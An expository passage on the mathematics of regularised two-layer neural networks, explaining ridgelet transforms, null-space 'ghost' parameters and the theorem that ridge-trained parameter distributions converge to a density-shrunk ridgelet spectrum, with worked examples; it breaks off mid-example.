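# What the parameters of a regularised two-layer network converge to as width and sample size grow

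## Two-layer networks as distributions over parameters

A two-layer neural network is a weighted sum of many simple functions, called hidden units, which share one form and differ only in a few adjustable parameters. Training chooses those parameters so that the sum fits a set of examples. In a network with thousands of units, the individual parameters are not very informative, so it is natural to study how the units are distributed over the possible parameter values, and what this distribution converges to as first the number of units and then the number of examples grows. *Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum* (Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda, 2021) gives the best-known explicit answer. Under a particular penalty and some conditions on the units, the limit is an integral transform of the function that generated the examples.

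### The network and its training

An input x is a vector of m real numbers. Hidden unit number j has a weight vector a_j, also of m numbers, and an offset b_j, and it computes σ(a_j·x − b_j). Here a_j·x is the dot product, and σ is a fixed function of one variable, the activation function. Common choices are tanh and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The network multiplies the result of each unit by an output weight c_j and adds everything up:

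g(x) = c_1 σ(a_1·x − b_1) + … + c_d σ(a_d·x − b_d).

The width d is the number of units, and the pairs (a_j, b_j) are the hidden weights. The name "two-layer" refers to the two layers of weights, hidden and output. A network of width d has d(m + 2) adjustable numbers.

Training starts from N examples (x_i, y_i). The square loss on one example is (y_i − g(x_i))², and its average over the N examples is the training risk, or empirical risk. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh input from the distribution P that produced the training inputs. It is the risk that matters for prediction, but it cannot be computed from the data. A flexible network can reduce the training risk to zero by memorising the examples while the population risk stays large. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) describes the usual remedy, regularised empirical risk minimisation,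 which chooses the parameters that minimise the training risk plus a penalty on their size. An L2 penalty on the output weights c_j is a number β times the sum of the c_j². The 2021 theorem assumes that the labels carry no noise, so y_i = f(x_i) for some target function f.

The objective is convex in the output weights but not in the hidden weights (Fang, Dong and Zhang, 2020, *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*). Convexity means that the objective at a point between two parameter settings never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of its values at those settings, so every local minimum is global. If the hidden weights are frozen and only the c_j are trained, with the square loss and an L2 penalty, the problem is ridge regression, which has exactly one solution for β > 0.

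### From a list of weights to a measure

A small example shows where the trouble with the hidden weights comes from. Take one-dimensional inputs, the ReLU activation and three units, all with a = 1. Let the offsets be 0, 1 and 2 and the output weights 1, −2 and 1:

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

This function is a tent that is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, returns to zero at x = 2 and stays there. The order of the three units doesn't affect the function, so six different lists of weights describe it. Swapping the first two units and averaging the old list with the new one, entry by entry, gives a network with two units that each have offset ½ and output weight −½, plus the unchanged third unit. At x = 1, this network's output is −½ instead of 1. The midpoint between two perfect fits is therefore a bad fit, and an objective with this property cannot be convex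 in the weights.

The order disappears if a measure replaces the list. Write δ(a, b) for the Dirac measure at the point (a, b), which places a mass of one there and nothing elsewhere; integrating a function against it simply returns the value of the function at that point. The tent network becomes

ν = δ(1, 0) − 2 δ(1, 1) + δ(1, 2).

The measure ν is signed because one of its masses is negative, and it does not depend on the order of the units. Integrating σ(ax − b) against ν over all (a, b) gives back the three-term formula for the tent. In *A unified Fourier slice method to derive ridgelet transform*, Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2024) count it as an advantage of this description that the same integral can represent an ordinary network, using finitely many point masses, or a network of infinite width, using a smooth density. Different networks can have the same ν. For example, ν does not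 change if we split the middle unit into two units with output weight −1 each, or add a unit with output weight zero.

The network output is linear in ν even though it is nonlinear in a and b. For example, a ReLU unit with a = 1 and output weight 1 outputs ½ at x = ½ if its offset is 0, and 0 if its offset is 1. Moving the unit halfway, to offset ½, gives an output of 0 at that point. Putting half of the mass at each of the original offsets instead gives ¼, the average of the two outputs. Mixing measures always mixes their outputs in the same proportions, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in ν.

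For this reason, Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026) train directly over measures in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*. They penalise the total variation norm, which is the total absolute mass of the measure. For the tent, this norm is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Although the problem is convex over measures, the space of measures is infinite-dimensional, and the networks of width d do not form a convex set inside it, because the average of two of them can have 2d units. Bach and Chizat therefore drop the restriction to d units, minimise over all measures of the relevant kind, and then ask how the finite network relates to that larger problem. The convex problem has bad local minima when written in terms of a, b and c. Sonoda and colleagues explain why using the chain rule. Adjusting the weights of a finite network moves ν only in certain directions,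 and the slope of the loss can vanish in all of those directions while the loss still decreases in some other direction.

### Positions, coefficients and their product

The measure ν combines where a network's units lie with how much weight each one has. Sonoda, Ishikawa and colleagues (2018) keep the two separate in *The global optimum of shallow neural network is attained by ridgelet transform*, and this separation matters for what follows.

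The hidden-weight distribution λ is a positive measure that records only positions. For the tent, we can take λ = δ(1, 0) + δ(1, 1) + δ(1, 2). The coefficient function γ gives the output weight at each position, so γ(1, 0) = 1, γ(1, 1) = −2 and γ(1, 2) = 1, and its values elsewhere don't matter. The parameter distribution is the product ν = γλ, whose mass at each position is the mass of λ times the value of γ.

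The parameter distribution can be uneven even when the hidden weights are evenly spread. In the tent network, λ has equal masses at equal spacing, but half of the absolute mass of ν lies on the middle unit. In a wide network, λ may be uniform while γ is close to zero over most of the region, in which case all the structure of the trained network is in γ.

The split of ν into γ and λ is also not unique. Doubling λ and halving γ leaves ν, the function and the total variation norm, ∫ |γ| dλ, unchanged, but halves the L2 penalty, ∫ γ² dλ. An L2 penalty on the coefficients therefore does not depend on ν alone, and it has a definite meaning only once the total mass of λ is fixed.

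The literature is not consistent about names. In the ridge-regression paper, Sonoda and colleagues use "parameter distribution" for γ. *On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights* (Sonoda, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the signed measure, which is the usage here. Bach and Chizat work with a probability measure on the triples (c, a, b). Ignoring c in that joint measure gives λ, and averaging c at each position gives ν, in both cases up to a constant factor. The joint measure contains more information than either λ or ν. For example, two units at the same position with output weights 1 and −1 cancel in ν but remain distinct in the joint measure.

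The map from coefficients to functions is the synthesis operator S:

S[γ](x) = ∫ γ(a, b) σ(a·x − b) dλ(a, b).

S depends on λ, and we write S_λ when more than one λ is involved. S produces finite networks when λ is a finite sum of point masses, and continuous networks when λ is the uniform measure on a region. S is linear, and if σ is bounded and λ has finite total mass, a small mean-square change in γ changes the network function only slightly. But S is not one-to-one, so many coefficient functions can give the same network function.

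### Two kinds of convergence

The distribution for a network of width d consists of point masses and has no density, so it can approach a continuous distribution only in a sense that smooths out the points. The standard choice is weak convergence, where a sequence of measures λ_d converges to λ if ∫ h dλ_d tends to ∫ h dλ for every bounded continuous test function h.

For example, the distribution with an atom of mass 1/d at each of the points 1/d, 2/d, …, 1 converges to the uniform distribution on the unit interval as d grows, in the sense that the integral of every continuous test function h converges to its integral against the uniform distribution. For h(b) = b², the integral is the average of the squares of these points, which is 0.385 for d = 10 and about 0.338 for d = 100, and tends to ⅓. Continuity is essential because a test function equal to 1 at rational points and 0 elsewhere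 would give 1 for every d and 0 for the uniform distribution.

The positive and negative masses of signed measures can cancel in the limit. For example, the measure that puts mass 1 at 0 and mass −1 at 1/d converges weakly to zero as d grows, although its total absolute mass is 2 for every d.

Trained networks are easier to compare through the measure ν than through the coefficient function γ, because a network of width d determines γ at only d points, and these points change with d. Parameter convergence therefore means that ∫ h γ_d dλ_d tends to ∫ h γ dλ for every test function h. Function convergence means that the outputs S[γ_d](x) approach a limiting function, for instance in mean square over the inputs.

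Convergence of the parameter distributions usually implies convergence of the network outputs. For a fixed input x, σ(a·x − b) is a function of (a, b), and integrating it against ν gives the network output at x. This function is an admissible test function if σ is continuous and the hidden weights stay in a bounded region. ReLU units are unbounded when the offsets may be arbitrarily large, but *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) normalises a to length 1 and subtracts max(0, −b) from each unit, which makes the difference bounded and continuous in the hidden weights.

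The converse fails. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh unit at (a, b) and another at (−a, −b) with equal output weights cancel at every input. Adding such a pair to every second network in a sequence that has already converged leaves the functions unchanged, but makes the parameter distributions alternate and never converge. The cancellation does not have to be exact. In *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2021) draw units at random from a suitable nonzero measure and obtain networks whose absolute output weights always sum to 1. The expected squared size of the output is a constant divided by the width d, so the functions vanish as the width grows, even though the parameter distributions converge weakly to the nonzero measure.

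A small training loss is therefore weak evidence about where the parameters are. In the ridge-regression paper, Sonoda and colleagues criticise the mean-field literature on these grounds. That literature follows the distribution of units during gradient training, and they argue that its results establish only convergence of functions. This seems too strong, because the theorem that Bach and Chizat present gives weak convergence of the distribution of units as the width grows, at each fixed training time. The theorem does not establish whether that distribution converges as training continues.

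### The finite training problem and its double limit

The 2021 theorem confines the hidden weights to a bounded region. Each of the m coordinates of a lies between −A and A, and b lies in an interval of length T with its two ends joined, which makes sense because the theorem takes σ to be periodic with period T. The volume of this region is C₀ = (2A)^m T. In this setting Sonoda and colleagues minimise

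(1/N) Σ_i | f(x_i) − (C₀/d) Σ_j c_j σ(a_j·x_i − b_j) |² + β_d (C₀/d) Σ_j c_j²

over all the c_j and all the hidden weights in the region, where i runs over the N examples and j over the d units. The subscript on β_d allows the L2 weight to vary with the width, provided it tends to some fixed β > 0.

The factor C₀/d is the mass of each unit, so λ_d, the hidden-weight distribution at width d, has total mass C₀ at every width, the same as the uniform measure da db on the region. For example, with m = 1, A = 10 and T = 1, C₀ is 20, and a unit has mass 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 1,000. With this scaling, both sums over j approximate integrals over the region, and they have finite limits if the units spread out evenly and the coefficients converge.

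The factor also affects the penalty. The output of unit j is multiplied by w_j = C₀c_j/d, and in terms of these effective output weights the penalty equals (β_d d/C₀) Σ_j w_j². With β_d fixed, the coefficient on the squared effective weights therefore grows in proportion to the width. Keeping that coefficient constant while widening an ordinary network makes β_d go to zero like 1/d, a case the theorem does not cover.

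In terms of S, the objective is

∫ | f(x) − S_λ[γ](x) |² dP(x) + β ∫ γ(a, b)² dλ(a, b),

with λ_d in place of λ, β_d in place of β, and in place of P the empirical measure P_N, which gives mass 1/N to each training input. For a given λ and β > 0 there is exactly one minimising γ. Growing the sample moves P_N towards P, and growing the width moves λ_d towards a continuous distribution of hidden weights. Sonoda and colleagues assume that this distribution is the uniform one; the training objective does not impose it.

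Let γ_{N,d} be the coefficient function of a trained network of width d on N examples, and λ_d its hidden-weight distribution. The question is which signed measure ν satisfies

lim_{N→∞} lim_{d→∞} ∫ h(a, b) γ_{N,d}(a, b) dλ_d(a, b) = ∫ h(a, b) dν(a, b)

for every bounded continuous h. The width goes to infinity first, with the training set held fixed, so the network eventually has far more units than there are examples. Only then does the sample grow, and because the training inputs are random, the outer limit is a statement that holds with probability one.

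## Why one function has many parameter distributions

The tent network of the previous section has a mirror image. Reverse the signs of a and b in all three units, keep the output weights 1, −2 and 1, and the network becomes

max(0, −x) − 2 max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, 2 − x).

This formula gives the same tent. For example, it equals 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 at x = 1 and 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 at x = 0. The two networks agree at every x because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Subtracting the mirrored network from the original therefore leaves x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 2), which is zero. Their parameter distributions, ν and ν′, have no position in common. Since the output is linear in the measure, (1 − s)ν + sν′ also produces the tent for every number s, so the tent has infinitely many parameter distributions.

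In general, if S[γ] = f and γ₀ lies in the null space of S, then γ + sγ₀ also solves the equation for any scalar s. N training examples place only N linear conditions on γ, and even knowing f at every point would not determine the null-space component. Something besides the fit, such as a penalty or the training procedure, must therefore determine the limiting parameter distribution. The ridgelet transform gives one explicit solution of S[γ] = f and also describes all the others.

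### The ridgelet transform

Fix a function ρ of one variable, which may or may not be the activation function. The ridgelet transform of f with respect to ρ is

R[f; ρ](a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(a·x − b) dx,

and R[f] without a second argument means that ρ = σ. Each value measures the overlap between f and a single unit at (a, b) with activation ρ. Murata (1996), Candès (1998) and Rubin (1998) discovered the transform independently of one another. The name comes from the shape of the function ρ(a·x − b), which is constant along every hyperplane perpendicular to a, like a ridge, and from the wavelets that ρ resembled in the original theory.

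The synthesis operator S turns coefficients into a function. R turns a function f into coefficients, and for a suitable ρ, applying S to those coefficients returns f. In this section S integrates over all a and over one period of b, with the uniform measure da db.

### Solving for the coefficients

Sonoda and colleagues derive the formula for R using a Fourier method that also works for other kinds of two-layer network. For an activation with period 1, the method goes as follows.

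Expand the activation and the coefficient function in Fourier series, σ(t) = Σ σ_n e^{2πint} and γ(a, b) = Σ γ_n(a) e^{2πinb}, where n runs over the integers. Let F(u) = ∫ f(x) e^{−2πiu·x} dx be the Fourier transform of the target, so that f(x) = ∫ F(u) e^{2πiu·x} du. Substituting the series for σ(a·x − b) into the network integral produces a factor e^{−2πinb} in each term, and the integral over b then picks out γ_n(a):

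S[γ](x) = Σ_n σ_n ∫ γ_n(a) e^{2πin a·x} da.

Now assume that σ has mean zero, so σ_0 = 0 and the n = 0 term drops out. In every other term, change the variable to u = na, which replaces da with du/|n|^m:

S[γ](x) = ∫ [ Σ_{n≠0} σ_n γ_n(u/n) / |n|^m ] e^{2πiu·x} du.

The right-hand side has the same form as the formula for f. So S[γ] = f holds exactly when, for every frequency u,

Σ_{n≠0} σ_n γ_n(u/n) / |n|^m = F(u).

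Many parameter distributions can satisfy this equation. A wave of frequency u in the network output can come from the basic oscillation of units with a = u, the second harmonic of units with a = u/2, the third harmonic of units with a = u/3, and so on. The target fixes only the weighted sum of these contributions, so each u gives one equation in infinitely many unknowns.

To find one solution, separate the two frequencies, u and n, by trying γ_n(u/n) = F(u) r_n. F(u) then cancels, and what remains is a condition on the numbers r_n alone, Σ σ_n r_n / |n|^m = 1. Let ρ be the real function with Fourier coefficients ρ_n = r_{−n}. The trial solution is γ_n(a) = F(na) ρ_{−n}, and summing its series over n gives

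γ(a, b) = Σ_n ∫ f(x) ρ_{−n} e^{−2πin(a·x − b)} dx = ∫ f(x) ρ(a·x − b) dx,

which is R[f; ρ]. Every ρ that meets the condition gives a solution, and different choices of ρ generally give different coefficient functions for the same f.

### Admissibility and the Plancherel formula

The condition on ρ is called admissibility. The ridge-regression paper takes ρ = σ, and for a bounded activation of period T it asks that

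σ_0 = 0 and T^{m+1} Σ_{n≠0} |σ_n|² / |n|^m = 1.

These requirements are mild. The sum is finite for every bounded σ, so subtracting the mean and rescaling is enough to make any non-constant bounded σ meet them. The mean of a ReLU restricted to one period is T/8. Sonoda and colleagues point out that adding a trainable constant to the network output would make the subtraction unnecessary.

If each coordinate of a lies between −A and A, harmonic n covers only frequencies u whose coordinates are at most |n|A/T in absolute value. Reconstruction, S[R[f]] = f, therefore holds in the limit A → ∞. For finite networks, Sonoda and colleagues draw (a_j, b_j) uniformly from a large enough box and set c_j = R[f](a_j, b_j). If f is smooth and decays rapidly, a wide enough network built this way approximates f as closely as desired on any bounded region. So at least one good network has output weights that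 follow the ridgelet transform, though this result doesn't establish whether training leads to it.

Admissibility of σ with itself also gives the Plancherel formula,

∫∫ R[f](a, b) R[g](a, b) da db = ∫ f(x) g(x) dx,

so R preserves total squared size. It follows from the same change of variable as before. Moreover, exchanging the order of integration shows that ∫∫ γ R[f] da db = ∫ S[γ](x) f(x) dx for any coefficient function γ. If γ is a null element, the right-hand side is zero, so γ is orthogonal to R[f]. Adding γ₀ to R[f] then adds ∫∫ γ₀² da db to the squared size and changes nothing in the output. Among all exact solutions, R[f] has the smallest squared size, and this is how an L2 penalty can single it out.

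### Why the activation has to be periodic

This argument fails on the whole real line for the usual activations. The sum over harmonics becomes an integral over a continuous frequency ω, and a function is admissible with itself only if its squared Fourier transform, divided by |ω|^m, has a finite integral. For tanh, the Fourier transform grows like 2/|ω| near ω = 0, so in one dimension the integrand grows like 4/|ω|³ and the integral diverges. For the ReLU, it diverges even faster.

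A separate ρ that oscillates enough to cancel the divergence avoids this problem. *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator* (Sonoda and Murata, 2015) uses such a ρ to prove reconstruction for the ReLU. But the Plancherel formula, which the 2021 limit theorem relies on, does not hold when ρ ≠ σ. A periodic activation has no frequencies between 0 and 1/T, so removing its mean prevents the divergence. The bounded range of b also makes it easier to pass from finite networks to the integral.

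Sonoda and colleagues regard periodicity as fairly harmless, since any finite dataset lies in a bounded region and T can be as large as one likes. This is reasonable as long as a stays bounded, but the theorem identifies the ridgelet transform only as A → ∞ with T fixed. With T = 1 and a = 10, a periodic ReLU unit repeats ten times on every unit interval, so it doesn't look much like an ordinary ReLU unit.

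### The cosine network

The simplest admissible activation in one dimension is σ(t) = √2 cos(2πt), with T = 1. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are σ_1 = σ_{−1} = 1/√2, so the admissibility sum is ½ + ½ = 1.

Take an even target f, whose Fourier transform F is real. Expanding cos(2π(ax − b)) and dropping the sine part, which integrates to zero against f, gives

R[f](a, b) = √2 F(a) cos(2πb).

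Feed this back into the network. The output is

S[R[f]](x) = 2 ∫ F(a) [ ∫₀¹ cos(2πb) cos(2πax − 2πb) db ] da.

The inner integral equals ½ cos(2πax), so the output is ∫ F(a) cos(2πax) da, which is the inverse Fourier transform of F and therefore equals f(x). In this case the ridgelet transform is the Fourier transform with an extra cosine in b.

The Gaussian f(x) = e^{−πx²} is its own Fourier transform, so R[f](a, b) = √2 e^{−πa²} cos(2πb). The squared L² norms of f and R[f] are both 1/√2, as the Plancherel formula requires. Restricting a to |a| ≤ A with A = 1 gives an output of about 0.988 at x = 0 instead of 1. With A = 2, the error there is below one part in a million.

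For any function g, the coefficient function g(a) cos(4πb) is a null element of this network. It gives zero output because cos(4πb) is orthogonal over a period to every shift of cos(2πb).

### A periodic ReLU network that outputs zero

One might suspect that the cosine is a special case because it has so few harmonics. The periodic ReLU has infinitely many. Let σ(t) = max(0, t) − 1/8 for t between −½ and ½, repeated with period 1, and consider

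γ₀(a, b) = e^{−πa²} cos(4πb).

Its total absolute mass is 2/π, or about 0.64, but the network S[γ₀] is zero at every x.

The units cancel in groups of four. For any (a, b), let z = ax − b. The units at (a, b), (−a, −b), (a, b + ½) and (−a, −b − ½) receive the inputs z, −z, z − ½ and ½ − z, and all four have the same coefficient in γ₀. With z = 0.3, their outputs are 0.175, −0.125, −0.125 and 0.075, which add up to zero. This works for every z because σ(z) + σ(−z) is a triangle wave, equal to |z| − ¼ near the origin, which changes sign when shifted by half a period. The whole integral splits into such groups. In the Fourier equation, σ_2 = i/(8π) and σ_{−2} = −i/(8π), so equal coefficients at a and −a cancel.

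This γ₀ is, up to a constant factor, a ridgelet transform of a Gaussian with ρ(t) = cos(4πt). The appendix to the ridge-regression paper states more broadly that ρ(t) = cos(kπt) gives null elements of the periodic ReLU for every whole number k. This is false for k = 2, because the coefficient of cos(2πt) in the periodic ReLU is −1/π². In one dimension, that choice of ρ therefore returns f multiplied by −1/(2π²) instead of zero. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that the null space is nontrivial.

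### The whole null space

The July 2026 revision of *Ghosts in Neural Networks* completely describes the null space for a class of activations on the real line that includes ReLU and tanh. "Ghost" is a term from tomography for a part of an image that does not affect the measurements.

The argument is easiest to follow at one fixed input x. Let q_x(z) be the total coefficient on all units with a·x − b = z. The network output at x is then ∫ q_x(z) σ(z) dz, so a coefficient function is null exactly when this integral vanishes for almost every x. That is a single linear condition on each function q_x, and a function has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Sonoda and colleagues turn this into a formula. Choose any orthonormal basis e_1, e_2, … of the square-integrable functions of x. Every null element then has exactly one expansion

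γ₀ = R[e_1; ρ_1] + R[e_2; ρ_2] + …,

in which every ρ_i fails admissibility completely, meaning that its pairing with σ is zero. Conversely, every convergent series of this kind is null. All the solutions of S[γ] = f therefore have the form R[f; ρ] + γ₀, with one fixed admissible ρ.

To include ReLU and tanh, the theorem has to measure coefficient functions in a special way. With the ordinary squared size ∫∫ γ² da db, the operator S is not bounded for the ReLU, so a small γ can produce an arbitrarily large output and infinite sums can't safely be passed through S. The remedy is a second term in the norm. In the simplest cases it amounts to a constant times

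∫∫ (1 + z²)^t q_x(z)² dz dx,

which makes it expensive to place coefficients where |a·x − b| is large. The exponent t has to match the growth of the activation. The ReLU needs t > 3/2, and t = 2 covers both ReLU and tanh.

A null space of this size can store many other functions. In the cosine network, if G is the Fourier transform of a second even function g, adding 2√2 G(2a) cos(4πb) to the coefficients of f leaves the output equal to f. With the activation √2 cos(4πt), however, the same coefficients output g. Sonoda and colleagues prove that an infinite sequence of functions can be stored like this, provided their squared sizes have a finite sum. They also show how to output a stored function without changing the activation, by adding coefficients that represent the difference between that function and the current output. This would work equally well if nothing had been stored, so it is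 weak evidence that trained networks use null components.

The first version, in 2021, argued that ignoring the null part of the parameters could tighten guarantees on the population risk. The 2026 version drops this claim. Only the non-null part affects the output, but a guarantee for finite samples would also have to relate the norm of a finite network to the norm in the theorem.

### Null elements in finite networks

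The spaces in this theorem contain no point masses, so finite networks need separate treatment. The networks of randomly drawn units in the previous section are finite versions of null elements, because they are sampled from a measure with zero output. Each sampled unit contributes a random function with mean zero, and the average of d independent contributions shrinks like 1/√d. Because tanh never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the root-mean-square output of these networks with tanh units can be kept to 1/√d or less at every width d. For example, a tanh network with 10,000 units can have total absolute output weight 1 and a root-mean-square output of 0.01 or less.

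But a finite network need not have an exact null space. With the hidden weights fixed, d distinct units may well be linearly independent, and then only zero output weights give the zero function. Exact cancellation in a finite network depends on symmetries of the activation. The cancelling tanh pairs in the previous section are one example. For the ReLU, the tent minus its mirror image is one case of a more general identity.

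Sonoda and colleagues checked the continuous formulas numerically for f(x) = sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, using a tanh activation and several choices of ρ built from derivatives of the Dawson function, a smooth odd function that decays slowly. They evaluated the integrals with a fixed grid of hidden weights on boxes of half-width 40, 80 and 160, then extrapolated to an infinite box. The combined grid corresponds to a network of about two million units.

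Two admissible choices, the second and fourth derivatives, reproduced f with root-mean-square errors of 0.00063 and 0.00071. The first and third derivatives gave exactly zero, but only because opposite tanh units cancel in pairs. The difference between the two admissible choices is more informative because it has no such pairing. Its output had a root-mean-square size of 0.0011, compared with about 0.71 for f, and never exceeded about 0.01.

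The paper's earlier constants were less convincing because they were tuned by hand and did not make the two choices equally admissible. The box also extended only to 5. With those constants and that box, the same difference leaves a residual of 0.24 even when the integration is accurate. The new calculation supports the formula, but it involves no training, so it does not show how large the null part of a trained network is.

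The 2026 version also links to a blueprint of the theory in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A blueprint presents the informal mathematics alongside the Lean code and shows which results depend on which. Sho Sonoda's Japanese seminar slides, *数学における AIの理論と実践* (園田, 2026), list the project under functional analysis. Sonoda also warns that code that passes the checker can still contain a definition that differs from the intended one, or an assumption that is too strong.

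### The smallest solution depends on the norm

A natural choice among the many solutions is the smallest, which is defined only once a norm is fixed. Suppose a network has two identical units with output weights u and v, and fitting the data requires u + v = 1. All weights that satisfy this constraint give the same function, but minimising u² + v² gives u = v = ½, while minimising u² + 4v² gives u = 0.8 and v = 0.2.

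The smallest coefficient function for a given target also depends on which norm is minimised. In the periodic theory the norm is ∫∫ γ² da db, and the smallest solution is the ridgelet transform R[f; σ]. On the real line, Sonoda and colleagues show that the smallest solution is a ridgelet transform of f with a function ρ that depends on both σ and the exponent t in the norm. For tanh, both t = 1 and t = 2 are allowed, and they give different ρ and therefore different parameter distributions for the same target.

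For a Gaussian activation in one dimension, t can even be 0, and the answer then has a closed form: up to a constant, the Fourier transform of ρ is that of σ multiplied by |ω|/(1 + |ω|). This factor is ½ at ω = 1 and about 0.09 at ω = 0.1, so ρ keeps the fast oscillations of the activation and loses most of the slow ones.

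## What the L2 penalty selects

The L2 penalty measures the size of a coefficient function γ by ∫∫ γ² da db. For a periodic activation, the smallest exact solution by this measure is the ridgelet transform R[f]. But training balances the penalty against the fit, which is measured only where there are inputs, so the minimiser is the ridgelet transform of a different function. Theorem 3.3 of the ridge-regression paper by Sonoda and colleagues gives the minimiser as R[pf/(β + p)], where p is the probability density of the inputs, plus an error that vanishes as the region of hidden weights grows.

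The theorem concerns an idealised problem in which the width is infinite, the hidden weights have the uniform measure da db on the region |a_i| ≤ A, and the population risk replaces the training risk, as if p were known. It also assumes that the target f is bounded and square-integrable, that p is bounded, and that σ is admissible with itself.

### The ridge formula for a continuum of units

The objective is

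J(γ) = ∫ (f − S[γ])² p dx + β ∫∫ γ² da db,

where S integrates over the region. Replace γ by γ + εη, for a number ε and any coefficient function η. The change in J is

−2ε [ ∫ (f − S[γ]) S[η] p dx − β ∫∫ γη da db ] + ε² [ ∫ S[η]² p dx + β ∫∫ η² da db ].

The second bracket is positive unless η = 0, so γ is the unique minimiser exactly when the first bracket is zero for every η. To read off what this means for γ, move S from η to the other factor. Exchanging the order of integration gives

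∫ h S[η] p dx = ∫∫ S*[h] η da db, with S*[h](a, b) = ∫ h(x) σ(a·x − b) p(x) dx.

The operator S* is the adjoint of S. It is just the ridgelet transform with the density included, S*[h] = R[ph]. The first bracket is zero for every η when S*[f − S[γ]] = βγ, and solving for γ gives

γ* = (β + S*S)⁻¹ S*f.

This is the standard formula for ridge regression, with a continuum of units in place of a list of features. The inverse exists because β > 0, and it multiplies a function's norm by at most 1/β.

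The condition can also be written as γ* = R[p(f − S[γ*])]/β. So for every A, the minimiser is a ridgelet transform of the network's density-weighted residual, and is therefore orthogonal to every null element. In a remark on kernel ridge regression, Sonoda and colleagues write that γ* generally has a null component when β > 0. That cannot be right, because it contradicts this orthogonality. It also conflicts with their comment on Theorem 3.3 that the penalty removes the null component.

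### The proof of the theorem

If reconstruction, S[R[h]] = h, held exactly on the region, the answer would follow from the residual equation. Let g = S[γ*] be the network output. Applying S to both sides of the equation gives g = p(f − g)/β, so g = pf/(β + p). The residual f − g is then βf/(β + p), and substituting this into the equation gives γ* = R[pf/(β + p)].

For finite A, reconstruction is only approximate. The proof therefore starts from the candidate R[g], with g = pf/(β + p), and measures how far it is from solving the ridge equation. Let g_A = S[R[g]] be the output of the candidate network. By the Fourier calculation of the previous section, the Fourier transform of g_A is that of g multiplied by

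w_A(u) = T^{m+1} Σ |σ_n|² / |n|^m,

where the sum runs over the nonzero harmonics n that reach the frequency u, meaning that |n|A/T is at least as large as every |u_i|. This factor lies between 0 and 1 and rises to 1 as A grows, because σ is admissible. Since |g| ≤ |f|, g is square-integrable, and it follows that g_A converges to g in mean square.

Now apply β + S*S to the candidate:

(β + S*S) R[g] = βR[g] + R[p g_A] = R[(β + p)g] − R[p(g − g_A)].

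By the choice of g, (β + p)g = pf, and R[pf] = S*f. Applying the inverse of β + S*S to both sides gives

γ* = R[pf/(β + p)] + Δ_A, with Δ_A = (β + S*S)⁻¹ R[p(g − g_A)].

Write ‖·‖ for the square root of the integral of the square. The inverse contributes a factor of at most 1/β, and R preserves squared size by the Plancherel formula, so

‖Δ_A‖ ≤ (max p / β) ‖g − g_A‖,

which tends to zero as A → ∞. (A corollary that the published proof uses at this point prints gp where it needs R[gp].)

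The bound also roughly indicates how large A has to be. For the cosine network, w_A is 1 up to frequency A and 0 beyond it, so the error depends on how much of g lies above that frequency. If g is smooth, very little does, but if g has a jump, ‖g − g_A‖ falls only like 1/√A. Because the bound contains the factor 1/β, a weaker penalty may need a larger region.

### A separate shrinkage factor at each input

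With the error term gone, the network output is

S[γ*](x) = f(x) · p(x)/(β + p(x)).

The output at x depends on the target and the density at x and on nothing else. To see why, consider all the networks that produce a given output h. By the Plancherel formula, the smallest penalty among them is β ∫ h² dx in the limit A → ∞. Training therefore amounts to choosing the function h that minimises

∫ [ p(x)(f(x) − h(x))² + β h(x)² ] dx.

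The integrand at each x depends on h only through h(x), so we can choose h(x) separately at each x, and the best choice is pf/(β + p). The second term matters more relative to the first where inputs are rarer. The output is half the target where p = β, and zero where there are no inputs, whatever the value of f.

Sonoda and colleagues call the result a shrinkage estimator, since ridge regression always pulls an estimate towards zero. Unusually, the amount of shrinkage varies with the input density. If the inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, then p = ½ there, and β = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.83 inside the interval and 0 outside it. The parameter distribution is then 0.83 times the ridgelet transform of f, with f set to 0 outside the interval. A density that varied over the interval would also change the shape of the parameter distribution.

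The effect of β depends on the dimension because β is compared with a density. The standard Gaussian density peaks at about 0.4 in one dimension and about 0.0001 in ten. With β = 0.1, the largest factor is therefore 0.80 in one dimension and about 0.001 in ten, so the penalty shrinks a one-dimensional target moderately and a ten-dimensional one almost to zero.

The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the activation. If the admissibility sum equals K instead of 1, S[R[f]] is Kf, and β/K replaces β in the factor. In one dimension, K is about 0.020 for the periodic ReLU with T = 1 after subtracting its mean but before rescaling, so a penalty of β = 0.1 on that network is as strong as β = 4.9 on the rescaled one.

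There is no link between inputs because the hidden weights are spread evenly over an unbounded range of a. In the one-dimensional cosine network, if the hidden weights instead have a density v(a), symmetric about zero, the smallest penalty for an output h with Fourier transform H is β ∫ |H(u)|²/v(u) du. If v falls off at large |a|, the penalty is heavier on high frequencies and so favours smooth functions. When v is constant, the penalty weights all frequencies equally and does not discourage roughness.

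Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, study a case where the L2 penalty does favour smoothness. They take one-dimensional inputs and ReLU units, fix the hidden weights at random values, and penalise only the output weights. As the width grows, the network function converges to a variant of a smoothing spline, a curve that trades training error against the integral of its squared second derivative. The second derivative appears because a ReLU network bends only at the kinks of its units, by an amount proportional to their output weights. A given bend adds less to the L2 penalty where kinks are dense, because many units can share it. Such a network fills the gap between two data points with a smooth curve, whereas the limit in Theorem 3.3 is zero wherever p is zero.

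### A cosine target with Gaussian inputs

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, β = 0.1, and the activation be σ(t) = √2 cos(2πt) with T = 1. The target f is cos(2πx) for |x| ≤ 10 and zero elsewhere, because f has to be square-integrable.

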